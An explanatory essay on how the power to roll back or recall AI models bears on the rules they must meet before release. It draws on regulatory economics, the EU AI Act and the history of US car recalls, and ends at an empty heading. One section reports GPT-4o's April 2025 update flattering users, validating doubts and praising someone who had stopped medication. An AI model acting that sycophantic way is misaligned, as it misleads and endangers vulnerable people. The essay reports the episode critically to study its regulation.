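# How the power to roll back or recall AI models affects the rules they must meet before release

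## Rules before release and powers after it

Governments that want artificial intelligence (AI) models to be safe can act at two points. They can set conditions that a model must meet before its developer releases it, such as passing tests or carrying particular safeguards. Or they can allow the release and rely on powers to learn of failures afterwards, order repairs and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Governments can do both, as the European Union does. The question is whether regulators who can reverse a release demand less before it, and whether they should. The answers depend largely on what a reversal can achieve and how much damage a model can do before anyone carries one out.

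### The two kinds of rule

Lawyers and economists call requirements that apply before release *ex ante* regulation (Latin for "from before") and powers that apply after it *ex post* powers ("from after"). Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, compared safety standards, which apply before an accident, with liability lawsuits, which follow one. Economists had generally treated the two as substitutes, meaning that more of one reduces the need for the other. Kolstad and colleagues argued that under uncertainty the threat of a negligence suit does not produce efficient behaviour by itself, and that standards can make up the shortfall. That would make the two complements, meaning that each makes the other work better. Their result does not settle whether the same is true of pre-release rules and recall powers for AI, because a recall stops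 harm from continuing, while a lawsuit makes someone pay for it.

Ex ante regulation varies in strictness. Under an approval regime, a developer may not release a product until an authority agrees, which is how most countries treat new medicines. A mandatory test is less strict. The developer must show that the product meets a standard, but often doesn't need an official to approve that particular product. The EU's AI Act requires this, through a procedure called conformity assessment, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software. A design restriction governs how the developer builds, limits or safeguards the product. Under disclosure rules, the least strict kind, the developer must publish or hand over information, such as instructions telling a business customer what a system is for, but still decides whether to release it.

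The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies before release, but its purpose is to make it possible to interrupt a system after release. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), examines the requirement at length.

After release, developers monitor their products and send incident reports, which notify an authority that a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. An authority that learns of a failure may then order the developer to correct it or to suspend or remove the product. *Post-Deployment Accountability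 in AI Governance* (2026) calls monitoring, reporting and remedy after deployment "the dominant blueprint" for dealing with harm from AI.

EU law defines two forms of removal, recall and withdrawal. A recall, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use of" a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system still "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. For a toaster, withdrawal means taking it off shop shelves, and recall means getting it back from buyers. For most leading AI models there is almost no difference, because the model runs on the developer's own computers and customers reach it over the internet,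 so the developer can end new supply and existing use in one step. The difference is large again for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to copy and run.

Both EU definitions concern an AI *system*, the product that somebody uses, and the Act defines the general-purpose *model* inside it separately. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to a serious incident only when it involves a high-risk system, and leaves comparable action on models to the European Commission's discretion. The definition of recall also refers to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition fits a tool that a bank has bought better than a chatbot that millions of people use at home.

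### What a reversal reverses

People use "reversal" to mean three different things, and the power to do one does not necessarily include the power to do the others. A developer can roll back a model by restoring an earlier version. A developer or an authority can end access to the model altogether. Someone can also try to undo what the model has already done.

Rolling back an AI system can take more than restoring the old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools, and treats rollback as a procedure that operators should test in advance. Operators may need the old configuration, matching versions of the tools, and a way to return stored data to its former state. If the new version has rewritten the agent's long-term memory, they may also need a snapshot from before the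 change. Restoring the old agent does not undo what the new one wrote to outside systems. Undoing those changes may require a second transaction that cancels the first, and some actions cannot be cancelled this way. The paper recommends identifying such actions before switching the new version on and putting stricter controls on them.

Ending access to an AI system prevents it from doing more harm, provided that every copy is covered, but does not undo the harm already done. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses "debris" for what remains in an organisation after it withdraws a system, such as skewed risk scores in its records or staff who have lost the habit of judging cases themselves. The best-documented example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, with dual nationality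 as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, more than a year after the algorithm was last used, and official reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Officials did much of this damage, so the case is better evidence of how little switching off an algorithm repairs than of how much harm an algorithm does by itself. Frimpong's other case, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, is much weaker evidence, and Frimpong concedes that nobody has documented any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring.

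The EU's definitions of withdrawal and recall cover ending access and nothing else. Neither mentions effects that the system has already had.

### Who does the reversing

A developer can roll back its own model without anyone's permission. It has the usage data, controls the servers, and can act on a suspicion. But it also bears much of the loss that a rollback or recall imposes on the developer, its users and those who depend on the model, so it has reason to wait. A regulator has less of a stake in the product and knows much less about it. It needs legal power and grounds to use it, and it usually depends on the developer to carry out the order. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, one of them Claude Fable 5, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

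Perez asks four questions about stopping an AI system: what it is technically possible to stop, who has authority to stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. To measure how often stops happen, Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. No stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases that survived screening. Where one had been possible, the missing element varied with the harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody could usually have intervened, but no one had clear legal authority to do so. For vehicles and robots, it was mostly the technical means that were missing. The figures cover only publicly reported incidents, which may not resemble the rest, but they suggest that a legal power to recall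 models would solve only part of the problem.

### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 the American company OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that it later voluntarily rolled back. GPT-4o was then the default model behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI began sending out the update on 24 April, and it reached everyone by the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the effects.

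Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, and this quickly reduced the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday 29 April. The fuller account followed on 2 May.

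The correction lag, the time from the first harm until the harmful system has stopped everywhere, was at most about five days. The developer, which ran the model on its own servers, took about three days to notice the problem and decide what to do, and less than two to fix it.

Users noticed at once and complained loudly, but people inside OpenAI had noticed before the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the new version "felt off" and opened an internal discussion channel about its sycophancy. But in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people had liked the update and come back more often. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic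 had developed one in 2022. It released the update on the basis of the A/B test results, and later called this "the wrong call". A check before release could plausibly have caught the fault, and some of the company's own checkers did catch it.

The rollback replaced the model but could not retract the replies it had already sent. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported, including praise for a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Three months after the rollback, the brief still listed as an open question how OpenAI had informed the people who received such messages.

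The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the late-March one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Their reporting covers many months, so the cases are weak evidence about how well OpenAI handled those five days in April, but they do cast doubt on the version it restored. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate delusions, some users complained that they had lost a friend, so withdrawing a chatbot can also upset users who are attached to it.

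OpenAI responded to the episode by promising to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat faults of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch. A failure after release therefore led to stricter rules before release, which one would not expect if rollback powers were simply a substitute for those rules. But no regulator was involved in the promise, and Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had kept it.

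### From blocking one user to switching off the model

OpenAI used two corrections, changing the prompt and restoring an earlier version, but there are many more. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early full account of the idea in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Borrowing from how cybersecurity teams respond to intrusions, they proposed that developers of the most capable models prepare a range of restrictions to apply after release, and sorted these into five classes.

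| Class of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, end users or applications |
| Restrictions on capability | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text that the model can take in at once, limit how far it acts by itself |
| Restrictions on use | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing |
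| Shutdown | Pull the current version and perhaps earlier ones, power down the servers, delete the model, or bar its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the report's illustrations, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It limits the newest model to a short list of customers whose safety depends on it and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has a fix. The provision for also withdrawing earlier versions applies when nobody is sure that going back to one would solve the problem. In 2025, OpenAI was unsure of this, or should have been.

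O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which removes its cause. Closing the account of a user who is designing a pathogen is containment, and it fails if the design is already circulating. For such harms they want automatic correction, such as a filter that blocks the text before it leaves the model, because a human decision would come too late. But such a filter has to be in place before the harm begins, which makes this after-the-fact correction hard to distinguish from a design restriction.

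Many of the other tools also need preparation in advance. The developer has to decide what evidence will trigger a correction and who can order one at any hour. It needs contracts that allow it to interrupt service, and its customers in critical fields need a fallback. Full shutdown is the most disruptive option because it breaks whatever other firms have built on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone depended on them. The report raises the concern that companies will hesitate more as dependence grows. If that is right, reversing a release causes the least disruption in its first days, when the developer also knows least about the model's faults.

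The toolkit assumes that the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues regard the restrictions as largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download. They do not offer corrections as a replacement for care before release ("prevention is the best cure"). They warn that companies under competitive pressure could play down a model's risks to release it sooner, then rely too heavily on corrections afterwards. In 2023 they found evidence that some laboratories were delaying products for safety tests while others were rushing them out.

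## Why the power to correct later can justify lighter rules at release

O'Brien and colleagues proposed corrections as a backstop to care before release. But the better the backstop, the less that care is worth. Testing costs money and delays products that are mostly safe, and a regulator that can undo its mistakes has less reason to fear making one. This is the case for lighter rules at release, and it rests on five premises about what happens when a model goes wrong:

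1. Somebody notices the failure and traces it to the model.
2. Somebody with the power to stop the model decides to stop it.
3. The order reaches every copy.
4. All this happens quickly.
5. The harm done in the meantime is small, or somebody can repair it.

If all five hold, a regulator can demand less before release than it would if release were final, but that does not mean it should demand nothing.

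The argument can fail if even one premise is false. For OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, the first four premises held and only the fifth is in doubt. For the Dutch benefits algorithm, the fifth failed because switching the algorithm off did not repair the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model is either safe or unsafe and that the regulator does not know which. Let *p* be the chance that it is unsafe, *b* the monthly benefit if it is safe, *h* the monthly harm if it is unsafe, and *T* the number of months for which people would use it if nobody intervened. *L* is the correction lag in months. *R* is the reversal cost, the loss that a rollback or recall itself causes. On average, release does more good than harm if

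(1 − *p*)*bT* > *p*(*hL* + *R*).

The left side is the expected benefit. The right side is the expected loss, which is the interim harm (the harm done during the correction lag, *hL*) plus the reversal cost, both weighted by the chance that the model is unsafe.

Take *p* = 0.1, *b* = 10, *h* = 100, *T* = 24 and *R* = 0, where the money amounts could be in millions of euros. A safe model would bring 240 over two years, and the model has a 90% chance of being safe, so the expected benefit is 216. If nobody can withdraw the model, an unsafe one does harm for the full 24 months, 2,400 in total, and the expected loss is 240. Release is then worth −24, and the regulator should refuse it. If the regulator can stop the model within two months, the expected loss falls to 20 and release is worth 196.

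Now add a test that catches half of all unsafe models and passes every safe one.

| Case | Release without the test | Release with the test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal, monthly harm of 100 | −24, so the regulator refuses | 96 | 96 |
| Withdrawal after two months, monthly harm of 100 | 196 | 206 | 10 |
| Withdrawal after two months, monthly harm of 1,200 | −24, so the regulator refuses | 96 | 96 |

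If a regulator cannot withdraw the model after release, the test lets it approve a release worth 96 that it would otherwise refuse. If the regulator can withdraw the model in two months, the test adds only 10. If the test also delayed release by two months, the delay would lose 18 in benefit. The regulator should then require the test only if it cannot withdraw the model.

In the last row, the power to withdraw the model is unchanged, but the model does harm twelve times as fast, so the test is worth as much as it would be without that power. The protection a recall gives depends on the lag multiplied by the rate of harm, so a recall that takes two months protects very well against some models and hardly at all against others.

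The calculation so far also assumes that somebody notices the problem, somebody acts and the order reaches every copy. Suppose instead that each of these has an independent 90 per cent chance of happening, and that an unsafe model runs for the full two years if any of them fails. The chance that all three happen is only 73 per cent. With a monthly harm of 100, release is still worth about 136, but the test now adds about 40, four times as much as when the recall was certain.

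The reversal cost matters in the same way. If withdrawing the model would cost 1,000 because hospitals and banks had come to rely on it, release with a two-month lag would be worth 96, and the test would add 60. Finding a model's faults before release is therefore worth more when people will depend on it more heavily.

This analysis simplifies by assuming that the regulator knows *p* and *h*, that an unsafe model brings no benefit, that the test never fails a safe model, and that a large loss is no worse than many small ones with the same total. The last assumption favors recall the most, because people usually give catastrophes more weight than their contribution to the average loss.

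### Decisions that nobody can undo

Economists worked out a version of this reasoning for wilderness in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when its value as wilderness was uncertain and development was permanent. They found that the prospect of learning more gives preservation extra value, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, in a paper whose subtitle, *The Irreversibility Effect*, gave the result its name.

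Suppose that developing a valley would gain 10 if it turns out to be ordinary and lose 8 if it turns out to be precious, with equal odds. Developing it now is worth 1 on average. Waiting for the answer, and developing only if the valley is ordinary, is worth 5, minus any loss from the delay. A planner who builds now because the average is positive is therefore making a mistake if the delay would lose less than 4. But if the planner could restore the valley instantly and without loss, building now would also be worth 5, and waiting would gain nothing. A perfect power to recall an AI model would likewise remove this reason to delay its release.

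Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined how generally the prospect of better information favors keeping options open. In his set-up, a planner makes one choice, receives some information, makes a second choice, and only then learns the truth. When the first choice is all or nothing, expecting better information before the second makes it more attractive to keep options open. It adds no value to the irreversible option, because a planner who has already committed cannot use what he learns.

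Choices of degree are harder. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, and can pave more later but never turn highway back into farmland. Let *x* be the farmland left after the first choice, and *J*(*x*, ξ) the best result the planner can expect from the second, given *x* and his beliefs ξ about the future. Epstein proved that better information leads the planner to keep at least as much farmland if the marginal value of farmland, ∂*J*/∂*x*, is a convex function of his beliefs. Convex means that an extra hectare is worth at least as much on average across two possible beliefs as it is under the belief halfway between them. The highway example meets this condition because the extra hectare is valuable if the news favours farms, and does no harm later if the news favours highways, since the planner can still pave it.

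If the marginal value is concave, better information has the opposite effect. If it is neither convex nor concave, the effect can go either way. Household saving is one ambiguous case. A household that expects to learn more about its future does not necessarily spend less in the meantime, even though it cannot recover the money it spends.

Later work disagrees about how much this matters. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use might cause damage later, and found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence (roughly, how much a riskier future makes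 them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

So a regulator that must either approve or reject an irrevocable release can rely on the irreversibility effect. The effect often holds when a regulator chooses how many people may use a model during a staged release, too, but it isn't guaranteed.

### Rules and lawsuits

A second line of economics compares safety rules with lawsuits. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) starts from the fact that a firm usually knows more about its own risks than a regulator does. A uniform rule will therefore be too strict for some firms and too lenient for others. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes will use what it knows to choose its precautions. In Shavell's analysis, liability falls short because some firms could not afford to pay for all the harm they might do and some victims never sue. Safety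 rules can make up for both.

Kolstad and colleagues argued for combining safety regulation with liability because firms cannot be sure how a court will judge negligence. The usual conclusion from this literature is that a government should use both.

Like liability, a recall power has the advantage of using information nobody had at release. A regulator can also order a recall when the developer is nearly bankrupt or when no victim has sued, two situations in which liability works poorly. But a recall power deters less, because a developer that faces only the threat of a recall risks its future income from the model. It keeps what it earned before the order and pays nothing for the harm done in the meantime. If most of the harm comes early, the developer has little to fear, and it may become less careful if the regulator gives up pre-release rules in exchange for a recall power. Pairing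 the recall power with liability would restore some of that caution, at least for harms the developer could afford to pay for.

### Testing, release and withdrawal in one sequence

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyzes testing, release and withdrawal together. It starts with an ideal planner who cares only about society and controls every step. Nobody knows whether a product is good or bad for society, so the planner estimates the probability that it is good and revises that estimate as evidence comes in.

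The planner first tests the product, which costs money for as long as testing lasts and gives noisy results. If the planner's belief that the product is good falls to a lower threshold, the planner abandons the product. If the belief rises to an upper threshold, the planner releases it. While the product is on the market, society gains if it is good and loses if it is bad. Evidence keeps arriving, perhaps faster or slower than in testing, at no direct cost. If the belief falls to a third threshold, the planner withdraws the product permanently.

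Henry and colleagues proved that the withdrawal threshold lies between the thresholds for giving up and for release. Suppose the planner gives up below 30 per cent, withdraws below 50 and releases above 80. A product at 60 per cent should stay on the market if it is already there, but otherwise needs more testing. A product at 40 per cent is too doubtful to sell but still worth testing. A planner can therefore consistently set a stricter standard for release than for withdrawal, even if it can withdraw a product at no cost.

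Real firms behave differently from this planner. In the analysis, a firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, and it pays for the testing. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately, do no testing and never withdraw it. A regulator can make the firm liable for harm, order withdrawal when the evidence turns bad, or run an authorisation regime, setting the standards for approval and withdrawal while the firm decides how much testing to pay for.

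If a firm believes that the regulator will use its power to withdraw products, it will do some testing voluntarily, however expensive testing is. A product released on evidence that only just meets the withdrawal standard would probably come off the market almost immediately and earn nothing. A little testing before release gives the firm a chance to start with evidence further above that standard. This may be the best theoretical reason for a regulator with a recall power to demand less at release.

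The case for lenient authorisation is that some products benefit society much more than they benefit the firm that makes them. The firm pays for all the testing but receives only part of the gain, so it tests too little, and if the approval standard is high it may not test at all. Henry and colleagues show that the regulator should set the approval standard for such products below the one an ideal planner would use. When the benefits go mostly to the firm, it tests too much, because it keeps testing a doubtful product in the hope of approval. The regulator should then keep the planner's standards and use liability to discourage the excess testing, or set stricter standards than the planner's if it cannot use liability.

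So the leniency depends on how much of the benefit the developer keeps, and nobody has a good measure of that for AI. For very beneficial products, Henry and colleagues recommend being equally lenient about approval and withdrawal. They do not recommend easier approval in exchange for readier withdrawal.

Henry and colleagues point to aviation as an example of lenient authorisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and according to a 2015 government audit, one manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. But the same system certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which the government grounded after two crashes. The example shows that regulators are lenient, but it is weak evidence that they should be. Henry and colleagues concede that an industry can capture its regulator, and a captured regulator would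 be lenient too.

They also assume that withdrawal is immediate and complete and that everyone sees the firm's test results, and both assumptions favour later correction. They do consider harm that arrives in a single event instead of accumulating. In that case the harm is already done when the evidence comes in, and liability no longer leads the firm to withdraw the product, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

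### Promising not to look again

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, asked how the cost of undoing a decision should affect the decision. Their main example is a company merger, which an authority can block in advance or break up later. The authority does not know whether the merger will help or harm society. Unlike the wilderness planner, who learns by waiting, it can find out only by letting the merger go ahead.

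Once the authority knows the answer, it breaks up the merger only if the future harm would exceed the cost of the breakup. It should therefore block the merger at the start only if the merger is harmful on average and the cost of a breakup is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, it should approve even a merger that is harmful on average, just as the regulator in the worked example should approve a model that would be worth −24 if release were final.

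The threshold rises if the effects will last longer, because stepping in then prevents more harm. It also rises if the effects are more uncertain, even though uncertainty is usually a reason for caution. The authority can let good outcomes continue and cut bad ones short, so a wider spread of outcomes raises the average. This result holds only if the authority really can cut bad outcomes short, and it doesn't account for any special aversion to disaster.

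The power to reverse a decision can also do harm by discouraging the firm from going ahead. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give a numerical example in which an activity is worth between −0.5 and +1 to society in each period, with all values equally likely. The better the activity is for society, the less the firm earns. Undoing it costs 0.5, and the second period counts double. Suppose the firm earns 0.1 minus a quarter of the social value, which is within the range of profits the example allows. If the regulator promises never to reopen the matter, the firm goes ahead and society gains 0.75 on average. If the regulator keeps the power to reverse, society would gain about 0.79 on average if the firm went ahead. But the firm would expect to lose about 0.035, so it stays out and society gets nothing. The regulator therefore does better to give up the power.

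For this to happen, the activity must be good for society on average, and firms must profit least when society gains most. Ottaviani and Wickelgren say that the regulator could instead compensate the firm for a reversal, which would keep the power to reverse without discouraging the firm. The regulator could also promise to reverse only the worst cases, although outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had kept that promise. An AI developer that makes money from useful models and loses it on harmful ones does not fit their conditions. One that profits from keeping people hooked on a chatbot might come closer, but a regulator should not promise immunity to that kind of developer.

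Their finding about firms that can influence the cost of reversal is more worrying for AI. Such a firm will make its activity harder to undo than is good for society, because a high cost discourages the regulator from acting. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook did this when it began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's. In the notation of the worked example, *R* is then partly the developer's choice, and a regulator that approves a model because it would be easy to recall may later find recall difficult. Ottaviani and Wickelgren see this as a possible further reason for control in advance.

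The threat of reversal can improve a firm's conduct. If a regulator can undo a merger but cannot observe its effects directly, the merged company may hold its prices down to make the merger look harmless, which benefits consumers. A developer that fears a recall might likewise keep its safeguards stronger than it otherwise would.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, made the economic case for adopting new technologies slowly, with AI explicitly in mind. In their analysis, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming as years pass without one.

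Sectors should then adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because faster progress makes a disaster worse, and makes long-run growth so valuable that a few years' delay matters less. Private firms would adopt too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage.

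These numbers are illustrative, and the result reverses for technologies whose damage is smaller than their output. For these, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

Their formula also shows how much of the case for delay comes from irreversibility. A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds an expected loss, which is proportional to η, the probability that the sector cannot switch back. If η were zero, the expected loss would be zero too, and every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore dispute a premise of the argument for relying on later correction, that adoption can be reversed, rather than its logic. Their analysis also leaves out one reason for caution, the harm done before a correction takes effect, because it assumes that a sector that can switch back does so the moment disaster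 strikes.

They also use "irreversibility" to cover cases where the developer can still turn a model off. One of their examples is a language model in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. By then, schools would have changed their teaching around it, and pupils could turn to a rival model.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to a different assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, that society learns about the danger simply because time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people use the technology. If people learn by doing and can reverse adoption,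 the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt faster. Suppose the harm would be three times the benefit and the next period is worth 90 per cent as much as this one. A planner who could learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 33 per cent. A planner who can learn from full adoption and then stop should accept a chance of up to about 49 per cent.

Gans agrees that an optimistic planner should slow down if adoption is irreversible. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise refuse altogether, may still want to allow a little use to learn from it.

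The dispute is therefore partly about what can be learned in a laboratory. Gans grants that testing in advance works well for drugs and building materials, but doubts that it can show how people's behaviour will change once a technology is widespread. A laboratory test could have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but could not so easily have shown how people in a mental health crisis would respond to it over months of conversation. By the same reasoning, a regulator can leave more to later correction when harms appear only in use and build up slowly, but there is little excuse for releasing a model to discover something that a test would have shown.

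In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) extends his argument to the choice of policy. He considers two competing versions of a technology, where either may prove harmful and the harm can be discovered only through use. He compares banning the adoption or research of one version with taxes and with liability after harm occurs, and finds that liability often does best. Unlike a ban, liability makes firms weigh the possible harm against the benefit, even while the harm is uncertain.

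That conclusion is open to Shavell's objection that some firms could not pay. Lawsuits can also discourage useful work, and Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of liability. A more serious problem is that Gans assumes even the worst harm is no more than twice the gain from one step of technical progress, so that after two steps a harmful technology is worth using anyway. That may be a fair description of a biased recruitment tool, but it excludes the much larger harm that a system able to disable a power grid in an afternoon could cause, which is the reason for wanting rules before release.

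## What regulators of cars, medical devices and drugs have done

In theory, a regulator that can withdraw a product has some reason to demand less before the product goes on sale. American regulators of cars, medical devices and drugs have held powers of recall or withdrawal for decades, so their history can help show whether regulators have acted on that reasoning. Regulators are lenient for many reasons, though, and if one already demanded little before it could order a recall, the recall power did not cause that leniency.

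### Selling a car with and without permission

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards and can sell it without prior safety approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, after tests on sample vehicles.

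Authorities in both the EU and the United States can order car recalls, so recall powers alone cannot explain why only the EU requires approval before sale. The EU has also strengthened its approval and recall rules together. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed official tests with software that detected the test and cut emissions only while it lasted. In 2018 the EU rewrote its approval law to tighten supervision of the laboratories that test new types, require governments to check cars already on the road, and let the European Commission order recalls itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

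The American system of car regulation dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst recount in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that Congress wanted a new agency to write standards that would force carmakers to develop safety technology they would otherwise neglect. Congress gave the agency oversight of recalls "almost as an afterthought". Nobody expected much from recalls, because equipment failure caused very few crashes. The Act did not require carmakers to get new models approved before sale, and the recall power was too minor a part of the plan to explain why.

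In 1974 Congress strengthened the recall power by requiring carmakers to repair defects free of charge and report more to the agency. It also let the agency demand documents and inspect plants, and doubled the maximum fines.

### From writing standards to ordering recalls

For its first eight years, NHTSA could oversee recalls but spent most of its effort on standards. The balance then shifted toward recalls. By NHTSA's own account, no major new safety standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966 to 1970 to more than 39 million in 1976 to 1980. They kept growing, reaching about 147 million vehicles in 2011 to 2015, an average of 29 million a year.

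Mashaw and Harfst had already described this shift in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), and they blame mainly the courts. NHTSA lost six of the ten challenges to its standards that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. In the best-known case, brought by Chrysler and decided in 1972, the court sent back a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies precisely enough. Courts also wanted real-world evidence that a required technology was practicable. That evidence often could not exist, because carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply and the standards were meant to bring about technology that was not yet in use.

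Courts treated recalls far more favorably. NHTSA had to show only that a part important to safety had failed more than a trivial number of times. It did not need to explain why the part failed or point to any accidents. Failures that owners caused, for example by overloading a truck, could also count if the misuse was foreseeable.

Congress and the White House also pushed regulators away from safety standards and toward recalls. One standard had led carmakers to fit their 1974 models with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in October 1974, in the same law that strengthened recalls. From the mid-1970s, the White House also demanded increasingly strict cost-benefit analysis of new standards but never required it for recalls.

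Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks much of this account is wrong. In his 2013 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*), he agreed that NHTSA issued fewer final rules after its first decade, averaging 19 a year from 1977 to 1986, down from 49 a year in the previous ten years. But the drop came too late for the courts to be the obvious cause. NHTSA lost in court three times in 1972, yet issued an average of 56 rules a year from 1973 to 1976. The number of new proposals fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock. The number of defect recalls that NHTSA initiated did not rise after the court losses, and its later victories in recall cases brought only a brief increase. Coglianese thinks other causes explain the drop better: a new agency writes most of its rules early, public support for car regulation waned,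 and NHTSA's budget for research and operations shrank from 1972.

Coglianese also denies that the agency gave up on rules. Its safety regulations filled 218 pages of the federal code in 1976 and 572 in 2002. The average cost of meeting them was $268 a car from 1968 to 1978 and $760 from 1991 to 2001, both in 2002 dollars. Mashaw and Harfst reply, using the same NHTSA cost study, that about 98 per cent of the cost in 2001 came from standards already in force in 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them, which covered airbags and side impacts. Those upgrades were substantial, so it is too strong to say that the agency abandoned rulemaking. But the number of pages is a poor measure of how much a regulator demands, because many of the later rules required what carmakers were already doing. When NHTSA issued a standard for electronic stability control in 2007, about 98 per cent of the systems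 already in use met it.

Neither side of this dispute attributes the decline in proposals to the recall power. The timing does not rule it out, because the decline followed a law that both strengthened recalls and rebuked the agency for a rule. The recall power probably made the retreat easier, because recalls were popular and gave the agency other work to do when its rules were under attack. Nobody can know whether NHTSA would have fought harder for its standards without the recall power.

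### What recalls did for road safety

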